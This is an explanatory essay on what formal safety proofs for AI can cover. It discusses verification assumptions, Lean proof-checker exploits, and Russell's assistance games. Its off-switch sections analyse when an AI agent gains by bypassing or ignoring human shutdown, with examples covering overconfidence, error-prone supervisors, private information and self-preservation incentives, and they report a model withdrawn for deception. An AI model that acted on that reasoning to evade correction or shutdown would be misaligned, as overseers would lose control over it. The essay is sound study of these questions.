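# What Formal Guarantees for AI Alignment Can and Cannot Cover

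## What is a formal guarantee about an AI system?

A formal guarantee about an AI system is a mathematical proof that the system has a stated property whenever the listed assumptions hold. The property usually concerns safety, such as that a robot never strikes a person or that the chance of a given kind of accident stays below one in a thousand. Engineers have long written such proofs for compilers, operating-system kernels and aircraft controllers, which follow rules that people wrote. A modern AI system instead learns its behaviour from data, and nobody can simply read the rules it follows.

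Researchers are nonetheless trying to extend the method to AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argued that above some level of risk, developers should have to show quantitative guarantees of safety, because tests alone cannot justify enough confidence. Stuart Russell, one of its co-authors, is also known for "provably beneficial AI", a proposal for theorems about machines that are uncertain about what people want. The main criticism is that a theorem proved before release (when a system starts to act outside development and testing) stops applying once the system or its surroundings change. To judge that criticism, one has to know what such a theorem contains.

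### Proofs and tests

Suppose a robot fetches boxes from warehouse aisles that people also use, and the owner wants it never to share an aisle with a person. People can enter each aisle only through a gate, and a sensor detects whether anybody is inside. The robot enters an aisle only when the gate is shut and the sensor detects nobody, and the gate stays shut until the robot has left.

The owner could run the robot for 10,000 shifts and count the failures. A single failure would prove the robot unsafe, but 10,000 shifts without a failure would prove nothing about any other shift. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, trace this asymmetry to the logical form of the two claims. "The robot is unsafe" means that a bad case exists, so one example proves it. "The robot is safe" is a claim about every sequence of events of every length, so passing tests can prove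 it only if the tests cover every case. In practice they never do, because a machine with just 300 bits of memory can have more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and real machines have billions of bits.

A proof covers all the cases without checking each one. It usually relies on an invariant, a property that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out the failure. Here the invariant could be "if the robot is in an aisle, that aisle's gate is shut and nobody is inside." At the start the robot is at its charger, outside every aisle, so the invariant holds. The robot can enter an aisle only if the gate is shut and the aisle is empty. A person can enter only through an open gate, and no gate opens while the robot is behind it. Since no step breaks the invariant, it holds by induction after any number of steps.

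That argument works only if nobody climbs the gates and the sensor detects even a worker crouching behind a pallet. Every proof about a physical system depends on assumptions like these, so a formal guarantee always takes the form "if these assumptions hold, then this property holds".

Robots that move among people in the open have theorems of the same shape. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved with a theorem prover that if a robot starts at rest, and no obstacle ever moves faster than a stated speed $V$, then the robot never touches an obstacle while it is itself moving. Their controller may accelerate only when the gap to the obstacle is larger than

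$$v\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}A\varepsilon^2 \;+\; \frac{u^2}{2b} \;+\; V\left(\varepsilon + \frac{u}{b}\right), \qquad u = v + A\varepsilon$$

where $v$ is the robot's speed, $b$ its braking power, $A$ its maximum acceleration and $\varepsilon$ the longest time between two control decisions. The robot may accelerate until its next decision, by which time it has reached speed $u$; the first two terms are the distance it covers in doing so. The fraction after them is its braking distance from speed $u$, and the last term is how far the obstacle can travel before the robot has stopped. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared, accelerates at 1 and decides every tenth of a second. For people who walk at up to 1.5 metres per second it needs a gap of about 1.4 metres. For someone running at 3 metres per second it needs about 2.4 metres, and a robot built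 around the smaller figure has no guarantee when the runner appears. Even when the theorem applies, a person may still run into a robot that has stopped. Mitsch and colleagues count a robot as safe when it is not to blame for the collision.

Alan Turing's 1936 undecidability theorem implies that no procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe, but Kang and Kim point out that it doesn't rule out proving a particular program safe. Some safe programs have no proof, though, and there is no general rule for when to stop looking for one. Kang and Kim therefore advise building a system with its proof in mind from the beginning, which is not how today's large neural networks were built.

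### The parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues divide a guarantee into three parts. The specification is a precise statement of acceptable behaviours or outcomes. In the warehouse, the specification is that the robot and a person are never in the same aisle. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, here the gates, the sensors and the ways people can move. It has to be detailed enough to express the specification, so in this case it must include people. The verifier is a procedure that checks a proof, or other auditable evidence, that the system meets the specification within the model.

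Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, so the proof can come from any source, including an untrusted AI system.

Every proof about a real system has a trusted base, which is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be correct for it to apply to that system. For the warehouse, this includes the specification, the world model, the verifier, the compiler that turns the controller into machine code, and the motors that shut the gates. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) verifies software through which an AI agent acts, and lists the trusted base for its own theorem. The list includes the verifier and the compiler but not the AI model.

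AI agents wrote a file-compression library and proved it correct in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. One theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that another AI agent attacked the library with more than 105 million automated test runs and found no memory errors in the verified code. The agent did find a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on, and a way to crash the part of the library that reads archive files. The theorems covered neither fault, because the runtime is part of the trusted base and the archive reader had no specification.

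The verifier can fail too. In July 2026 somebody published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and according to Openwall (2026) both Lean's core checker and an independent one accepted it. Within days, Lean's developers fixed the fault, which had let a malicious program get any statement past the checker (Lean, 2026). In September they closed three more routes to a false proof, which an OpenAI researcher had found using the company's internal models (Lean, 2026). A false proof can also exploit the compiler. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that used a function whose compiled code and logical definition gave different answers.

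The three September routes needed deliberately constructed input, so they pose little threat to people who check their own work. They matter much more if a capable AI system supplies the proof of its own safety. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, expects more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs" (quoted by Openwall).

### Policies, decision processes and games

Theorems about AI systems share a small set of mathematical terms. A policy is a rule for choosing actions that gives the probability of each action the system might take in each situation, or state.

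A Markov decision process is a model with one decision-maker. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward or cost, and a fixed rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and action.

A Markov game has several decision-makers. Each has its own policy and may have its own reward, and the next state depends on what all of them do.

A warehouse with people in it is strictly a game, but a modeller can turn it into a decision process by fixing how the people behave, for instance by assuming that a worker tries to enter a given aisle with probability 0.02 each minute. The resulting guarantee holds for workers who behave that way, and may fail once they learn that the robot always gives way. A more cautious approach is to let people do anything within a limit, such as the top speed Mitsch and colleagues assumed, and prove the property for every behaviour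 within that limit. The robot must then act more conservatively, keeping 2.4 metres away from everybody because somebody might run.

### Three strengths of guarantee

Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by the range of cases they cover. Empirical evidence covers the tested inputs. A distributional guarantee covers inputs drawn from a stated probability distribution, and typically bounds how often failures occur. A universal guarantee covers every possible input.

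Tests can support a distributional claim, but only with an added premise. Suppose the robot completes 3,000 shifts without a failure. If those shifts were independent draws from the same distribution as future shifts, a failure rate of 0.001 or more would have produced at least one failure with about 95% probability, so the owner can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a car that drives a million miles safely probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. That conclusion is generous, because a car with exactly that rate would drive its first million miles without a failure 37% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence takes about three million failure-free miles.

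The premise fails outright when an adversary picks the inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that ChatGPT's developer evaluated it for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. A universal guarantee would still hold against such users, but only for inputs that the model includes, so it doesn't cover an attack through a channel that the modeller left out. Universal guarantees are also easiest to get for narrow properties. Moon and Varshney's method can cover a rule about which actions an agent may carry out, but they say it doesn't cover truthfulness. A weaker guarantee may be more useful than a universal one if it covers a property that people care about and the universal one doesn't.

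### From the model to the world

If a verifier establishes that the probability of harm during a task is at most 0.001 in the world model, that bound may not hold in the real warehouse.

The answer depends on how far modelled and real behaviour differ, and the standard measure is the total variation distance. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Harm is one such event, so its real and modelled probabilities cannot differ by more than that distance:

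$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \text{proved bound} + d_{\text{TV}}(\text{model},\text{real})$$

If the proved bound on the probability of harm in the model is 0.001 and the distance between the model and the real system is 0.05, the probability of harm in the real system is only guaranteed to be at most 0.051, which is 51 times the bound the verifier checked. Proving that harm is impossible in the model would lower this figure only to 0.05, so a tighter proof adds almost nothing until the model improves.

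A distance of 0.05 is also easy to reach. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) proves that the distance over a whole run is at most the sum of the mismatches at each step. An error of 0.001 per step therefore allows a distance of 0.05 after 50 steps, and after 1,000 steps the bound reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out. Dalrymple and colleagues use a slightly tighter formula: if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proved in the model holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$ after $n$ steps. For the same error, that gives 0.951 after 50 steps and 0.368 after 1,000. *RECREG* (2026) starts from the total error that a designer will tolerate and divides it by the number of steps. Keeping the model's contribution to 0.001 over 50 steps requires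 a model error of at most 0.00002 per step.

The inequality gives an upper bound, and the true probability of harm may be far below it, since much of the mismatch may have nothing to do with harm. Even a trivial mismatch can make the distance large. If the model predicts that the robot stops at exactly 2.000 metres and it really stops at 2.001, the distance is 1, the largest possible. Modellers avoid this by predicting ranges or adding noise. A harder problem is that using the bound requires knowing the distance, and data give the poorest estimates of it for rare situations, where many of the accidents happen.

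Rabiei and colleagues tested their version of the bound on a simulated drone. They trained a policy on a simplified model in which the drone reaches any commanded tilt instantly, then ran it in a fuller simulation where a separate controller had to produce the tilt. They tested each controller setting from 100 starting positions, and the drone left its safe region only when the controller was both slow and poorly damped. This fits the theorem, but the fuller simulation stood in for the real world, and the gap between it and a physical drone remains unmeasured.

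### The four assumptions

The premises of a formal guarantee for an AI system fall under four heads, apart from the soundness of the proof machinery itself.

1. The specification is right. The warehouse rule concerns people in the same aisle, so it permits the robot to knock a pallet through the shelving onto someone in the next one.
2. The world model is accurate. The sensors detect everybody, and the gates shut when the controller commands it.
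3. The system stays as analysed. Nobody installs a new controller or retrains the robot on last month's data.
4. Other actors behave as modelled. Workers do not prop the gates open to save time, and another company's robots do not open them.

Errors in the world model, changes to the system and unexpected behavior by other actors all add distance in the transfer inequality. A wrong specification adds none, because the bound is then correct but applies to the wrong event. Most of the argument over formal guarantees for AI is about whether anyone can rule out these four problems for a capable system, and for how long.

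Before release, developers can settle permanently whether the proof is valid relative to the specification and the model, provided the trusted base is correct. They can also ask other people to look for flaws in the specification, and they can measure the sensors and gates under current conditions. A proof finished before release cannot establish whether a sensor will later drift or workers will change their habits, though a system can watch for some of these changes. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method that places a verified monitor between a machine's controller and its motors. The monitor compares sensor readings with the model, and when they disagree it blocks the controller's decision and switches to a safe fallback. Most of the proof is finished in advance, and the monitor checks the remaining premises while the machine runs.

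This works where sensors can detect whether the assumption holds and where a safe fallback exists. A warehouse robot can usually just stop as its fallback. For an AI system that manages a power grid or advises a government, it is much less clear what stopping would mean or whether it would be safe.

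## What does "provably beneficial AI" prove?

A proof of safety is only as good as its specification, and Stuart Russell argues that nobody can write a correct one for a powerful machine in the open world. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people supply an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. His *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* compares this to the myth of King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he had asked for. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

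A fixed objective also gives a machine a reason to prevent people from correcting it. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine can rarely achieve its objective after somebody has turned it off, so most objectives give it a reason to stay on, even if it has no survival instinct. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

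Russell proposes three principles instead:

1. The machine's only purpose is to realise human values as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those values are.
3. It learns about them by observing the choices people make.

These principles require designers to specify which preferences people could have and how people's choices reveal them, rather than what people actually want. The guarantee then depends less on a correct list of goals and more on a correct model of human behaviour.

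### A game with a hidden reward

The third principle builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behavior. A robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning could infer that coffee is valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in using this method by itself. First, it could lead the robot to pursue coffee for itself, when it should make coffee for its owner. Second, watching is a slow way to learn, since the owner could explain the steps or show where the spare coffee is, and the robot could ask what a button does.

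Their remedy is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a Markov game with two players, a human and a robot, who always receive the same reward. That reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, which stands for what the human wants. At the start, chance draws $\theta$ from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees the result. At each step both players observe the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected total

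$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the two players' actions, and the discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. Researchers now usually call such a game an assistance game: the machine maximises a person's reward without knowing for certain what it is.

Teaching and asking emerge because better information raises the shared reward, even though the definition includes no bonus for either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example in which a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ can be any number from 0 to 1.

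Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1.00, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expects such behaviour would infer that $\theta$ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and would make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). At those limits, 92 items of the preferred kind are worth as much as 51 of each.

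A question takes up the person's time, so it is worth asking only if the answer could change what the robot does next. Deference means letting a person decide whether the robot acts or is switched off. It amounts to asking "shall I do this?" and accepting the answer.

The "solution" is the best pair of policies the two players could achieve if they agreed on a strategy before the game began. In the example, one paperclip and one staple are useful as a signal only because the robot interprets them that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it "clearly infeasible" to program both players this way in reality, and they leave open how a real person and a robot would arrive at matching strategies.

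### The off-switch theorem

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces deference to a single decision. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is $U$. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person; propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

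Theorem 1 concerns a rational person, meaning one who allows the action when $U$ is zero or more and presses the switch when $U$ is negative. With such a person, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off. If the robot also gives some probability to $U$ being positive and some to its being negative, waiting is strictly better than both. The proof takes four steps:

1. Acting at once has expected value $\mathbb{E}[U]$, and switching off has value 0.
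2. If the robot waits, the person allows good actions and stops bad ones, so the outcome is worth $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 otherwise. That is $\max(U, 0)$.
3. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages, so waiting is at least as good as either alternative.
4. If $U$ might be negative, waiting beats acting by the expected loss that the person prevents. If $U$ might be positive, waiting beats switching off by the expected gain that the person lets through. If both are possible, waiting beats both.

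The incentive to wait, written $\Delta$, is the gap between waiting and the better alternative. It equals the smaller of the two amounts in step 4:

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)],\; \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]\,\big\}$$

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2.

| Robot's move | Action is good (0.8) | Action is bad (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
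| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Wait for the person | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The incentive to wait is 8 − 4 = 4, which is exactly the expected loss that the person prevents, 0.2 × 20.

The theorem applies a familiar result from decision theory. Free information never lowers the expected value of a good decision, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. Here the robot learns from the person's choice whether $U$ is positive or negative. This information is worth 4 only because the person presses the switch when the action is bad. If lightning tripped the switch half the time regardless of $U$, waiting would be worth 2 and the robot would do better to act.

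The incentive to wait therefore shrinks as the robot becomes surer. If the probability that the action is good rises from 0.8 to 0.99, acting is worth 9.7, waiting is worth 9.9 and $\Delta$ falls to 0.2. The game has no penalty for waiting, but if consulting the person carried a penalty of even 0.5, this robot would act without asking. That is reasonable if its confidence is justified, but Theorem 1 offers no protection if it isn't. A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 expects 10 whether it waits or acts, so it has no reason to wait, even if the action is really worth −20 and a rational person would have stopped it if the robot had waited.

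Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots that were less confident than their evidence warranted. These robots had stronger incentives to wait, but they produced less value because they were worse at choosing which action to propose. The loss grew with the number of actions to choose from.

The theorem also covers a single decision in which the person is the robot's only source of information about $U$. Suppose the robot in the example could disable its switch, find out $U$ by itself and then decide. It would expect 8, the same as from waiting, so it would no longer strictly prefer to leave the switch alone. Step 2 also fails if the person makes mistakes or knows less about the action than the robot does.

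### What Russell claimed

Russell calls a machine provably beneficial if a person can expect more reward with the machine available than without it, whatever the person's reward function is. The waiting robot in the example comes close to this, because it delivers 10 or 0 and so never leaves a rational person worse off than they would be without it.

Russell claimed only that designs of this kind are provably beneficial "at least in simple cases", under assumptions that are "reasonable (if not strictly true)". He acknowledged that real people depart from those assumptions. They are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and they have limited powers of calculation, so their actions don't always reveal what they value. Someone who loses a chess game, for example, usually wasn't trying to lose. Russell thought that machines could learn from such behaviour only with much better models of human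 thinking. People also want different things, so the machine must mediate between conflicting preferences.

Because some people are evil, a machine that learns values by observation would need a way to filter out values that are incompatible with everyone's welfare, preferably without its designers imposing their own culture's values. Russell suggested a version of Kant's categorical imperative, in which a reward function that gives no weight to other people undermines itself because nobody would obtain much reward if everybody acted on it. He offered this as a possibility and proved nothing about it.

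His later statements are just as conditional. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) said that if machines solve an assistance game, "under certain assumptions we can prove" that people will be happy with the result. He counted changeable human preferences among the major unsolved problems, since a machine might satisfy people by manipulating what they want. He also said that "safe" is too general a property to define, so a developer should have to prove that a system will not cross specific red lines, such as copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. The off-switch theorem doesn't supply proofs of that kind, because it compares expected rewards and does not cover any forbidden act.

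In October 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests had shown it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. Russell's comment, in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, was "I think it's about time". According to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he now regrets having introduced the term "value alignment", because it leads people to think that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. He also rejects the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself. This restates the second principle, that the machine should never be certain, though the headline makes it sound like a retreat. He wants governments to require certification before release, as they do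 for passenger aircraft.

### From toy games to Minecraft

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved a small cooking task, in which the human chose actions partly to teach the robot the recipe, but said that real-world applications were still far off. Later games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

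In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. In a simplified version of Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Both can place and break blocks in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. The pair gains one point for every correct change and loses one for every wrong change.

PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then separated predicting from acting. Their neural network predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next, and a search procedure like those in Go programs uses these predictions to plan the assistant's moves. They trained the assistant with a simulated human player, which they built from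 18 recorded sessions with five people by combining imitation of those people with some planning towards the goal.

With the simulated person, the trained assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert reduced them only to 241. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections, such as when someone broke one or two misplaced blocks and it then broke the others.

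Theorem 1 doesn't cover this apparent deference. The game has no off switch, and the theorem describes a player that maximises expected reward exactly, while training produces a network that only scores well. Nobody has proved how close this network comes to the best possible assistant, even for the simulated person it trained with. The shared reward was also unusually easy to specify, because the house plan determines whether a block is right. A small change to that reward can change the assistant's incentives. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding a PPO assistant only for its own blocks, and warned that such a rule could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building.

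A theorem about learning arrived in 2026. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, with Russell among them, studied a game of $T$ rounds. In each round the person has a preference and acts, the assistant responds after seeing only the action, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Their algorithms guarantee, up to logarithmic factors, that

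$$\text{average reward} \;\ge\; \left(1-\tfrac{1}{e}\right)\times \text{best possible average} \;-\; \text{a term that shrinks like } T^{-1/4}$$

where the "best possible" is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. The factor $1-1/e$ is about 0.63, so in the long run the pair earns at least 63% of that. The last term shrinks slowly, and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two agree on a code beforehand, four times as many are enough.

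Searching every pair of policies is impractical, because ten preferences and ten actions for each player already give $10^{20}$ pairs. The algorithms avoid this search because each new signal and response available to the assistant adds less than the one before, which makes good approximations possible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% unless RP equals NP, and most computer scientists believe these two classes of problem are different.

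The guarantee also requires that the person follow a prescribed learning algorithm, that the assistant observe its reward after every round, and that the sequence of preferences be fixed before play begins. This last condition excludes the manipulation that Russell worries about. The guarantee of 63% of the best average reward concerns usefulness, and it allows the pair to lose the other 37% through some rounds with the worst possible outcome.

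### Language models

Today's language models are further from the theorem's setting than the Minecraft assistant is. In his 2024 talk, Russell objected that training on human text teaches a model to imitate people who have goals. The model may then pursue those goals for itself instead of helping people achieve theirs. Developers then train most models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a response can earn a high rating by fooling the rater, and that rating single responses discourages a model from asking questions. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person actually wants, so the assistant gains nothing by creating a false impression of success.

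Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to train a language model in such a game, with one model playing the user and another judging whether the user's task was completed. They did not include such a system in their experiments. The judge's score would replace the person's actual reward, which would bring back the problem of specifying the right objective.

A more modest approach adds the off-switch calculation on top of an unmodified model. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built a program that has a language model list several guesses about what the user means and weigh them. The program then simulates the user's possible answers to a question, estimates how much each answer would improve its next action, and asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. In a test with household cooking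 tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59% of the user's hidden preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a question-answering test where users could easily correct a wrong answer, it asked less and relied on those corrections.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models, by contrast, asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased, apparently because they spent the extra effort improving their answer to the request as they had already interpreted it.

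Language models simulated all the users in these tests, and a language model also produced the program's estimates of reward. The program's comparison of asking with acting is only as good as its list of guesses about what the user intends. If the user's real intention isn't on the list, the program can be as confidently wrong as the robot that was certain its action was worth +10.

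## Does the guarantee survive when the person errs or knows less than the machine?

The off-switch theorem assumes a person who knows exactly what the proposed action is worth and never makes the wrong choice. Real supervisors make mistakes and have only part of the machine's information. Without those two assumptions, waiting for the person's decision can be worse than acting without it, and when it is, a robot that maximises the person's reward will bypass the person.

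### A person who makes mistakes

In the running example, the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability $q$, whether the action is good or bad. A good action then goes ahead with probability $1-q$ and a bad one with probability $q$, so waiting is worth

$$0.8\,(1-q)\times 10 \;-\; 0.2\,q\times 20 \;=\; 8-12q$$

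Acting at once is still worth 4. Waiting is at least as good only when $8-12q \ge 4$, so the error rate $q$ must be at most 1/3.

That limit falls as the robot grows more confident. If new evidence raises its confidence from 0.8 to 0.95, waiting is worth $9.5-10.5q$ and acting is worth 8.5, so the robot waits only for a person who errs less than about 9.5% of the time.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Highest error rate at which the robot waits |
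|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0 | 6.7 − 13.3q | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 − 12q | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5q | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1q | 0.020 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10q | 0 |

If the robot's action has a 2/3 probability of being good, acting and switching off have the same expected value, so the robot waits for anyone who judges better than a coin toss. If the probability is 1, it waits only for someone who never errs, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved as a corollary of their theorem. They did not regard this as a defect in every case. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone has fairly good information about what it should do, and offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

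A single error rate is a crude model, because people usually take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore assumed the person allows an action of value $U$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. With $\beta = 10$, the person in the example blocks the good action 27% of the time and allows the bad one 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, so the robot waits. With $\beta = 20$, waiting is worth about 3.9, so the robot acts.

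If the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 \times (\text{average responsiveness}) \;-\; |\mu| \times \Pr(\text{the person overrules the robot})$$

Responsiveness is how much the chance of approval rises when $U$ rises slightly. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. As the robot learns, $\sigma^2$ shrinks and so does the benefit of waiting, but the loss from needless interference remains.

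Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped both the bell curve and the formula for human error. The person has only two options, so any irrationality amounts to a probability of picking the worse one. The robot's best move then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the person's reliability in each case.

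The robot's incentive to bypass a person depends on which kind of error the person makes. If the person approves everything, waiting is worth 4 in the example, the same as acting, so the robot has no reason to bypass them. If the person stops every bad action but also blocks 60% of the good ones, waiting is worth only 3.2, so the robot bypasses them.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a related objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to accept correction, but it has a stronger reason to study people until it has learned all it can about what they want. After that, it learns nothing new from a person's verdict. It may still be uncertain, but the person can't resolve the remaining uncertainty, so it acts on its best estimate. On this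 view, uncertainty about the goal makes a machine defer only for a while, and a more capable machine stops deferring sooner.

A machine with accurate beliefs stops deferring only when acting without asking serves the person better. Suppose the person errs 20% of the time and the machine is 95% confident that its action is good for them. Acting is then worth 8.5 on average and waiting 7.4, so the person gains 1.1 if the machine doesn't ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a machine that knows a person's values perfectly may not know some fact about the world that the person knows, which is a separate reason to ask.

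This reply relies on the robot's confidence being justified. If the true probability is 0.8, the same robot still acts, but acting is worth 4 and waiting 5.6, so the person loses 1.6 on average. People want an off switch mainly for cases in which the machine is wrong without knowing it, and in those cases a machine that follows its own calculation ignores the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that designers remedy this by representing the uncertainty accurately, which makes the guarantee depend on the quality of the machine's beliefs.

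### A wrong model of the person

More evidence does not always correct a machine's overconfidence. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) showed that a machine can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command if there are errors in the set of reward functions it considers. Suppose a programmer's mistake leaves a robot believing that an action is worth either +10 or +2, when it is really worth −20. The robot is unsure which value is right, but neither would justify stopping, so it has to interpret a press of the off switch as a human error. A hundred presses would only convince it that the person is unreliable. Carey argued for designs in which obedience depends on one small verified component, since nobody can be sure that a whole model of human values is correct.

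The robot can also misjudge the person's reliability. If it believes the person errs 40% of the time when the true figure is 10%, it acts and earns 4, although waiting would have earned 6.8. It would have to watch the person make decisions to discover its mistake, but it has stopped asking for them.

Asking people for feedback also takes their time. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main off-switch results require feedback to carry no penalty. Human error lowers the penalty at which the robot stops asking. At a confidence of 0.95, an error rate of 5% lowers it from 1 to 0.475.

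### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

Garber and colleagues, who include Russell, kept a perfectly rational person and free feedback but let each side have private information. In their File Deletion game, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has obtained code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

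| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Person has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Person has version 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a person with version 1.0 faces an average payoff of −1 and refuses, while a person with version 2.0 faces an average of +2 and agrees. The pair earns +2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so always waiting is worth 1.

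Under the best pair of policies, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks permission only when the code is modern. The person can therefore infer from a request that the code is modern, so a person with version 1.0 refuses and avoids the crash, while a person with version 2.0 accepts and gains 5. The four combinations yield 3, −1, 0 and 5, an average of 7/4. The assistant does better by sometimes bypassing the switch, even when the person is perfectly rational and their interests are identical.

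The original theorem holds in a narrower form. If the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, the assistant can always wait without loss, even if neither knows the full state of the world. If the assistant knows everything the person knows, it never needs to wait.

Deference does not always increase steadily between these two extremes as the person learns more. In an example from Garber and colleagues, the operating system is now version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely.

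| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

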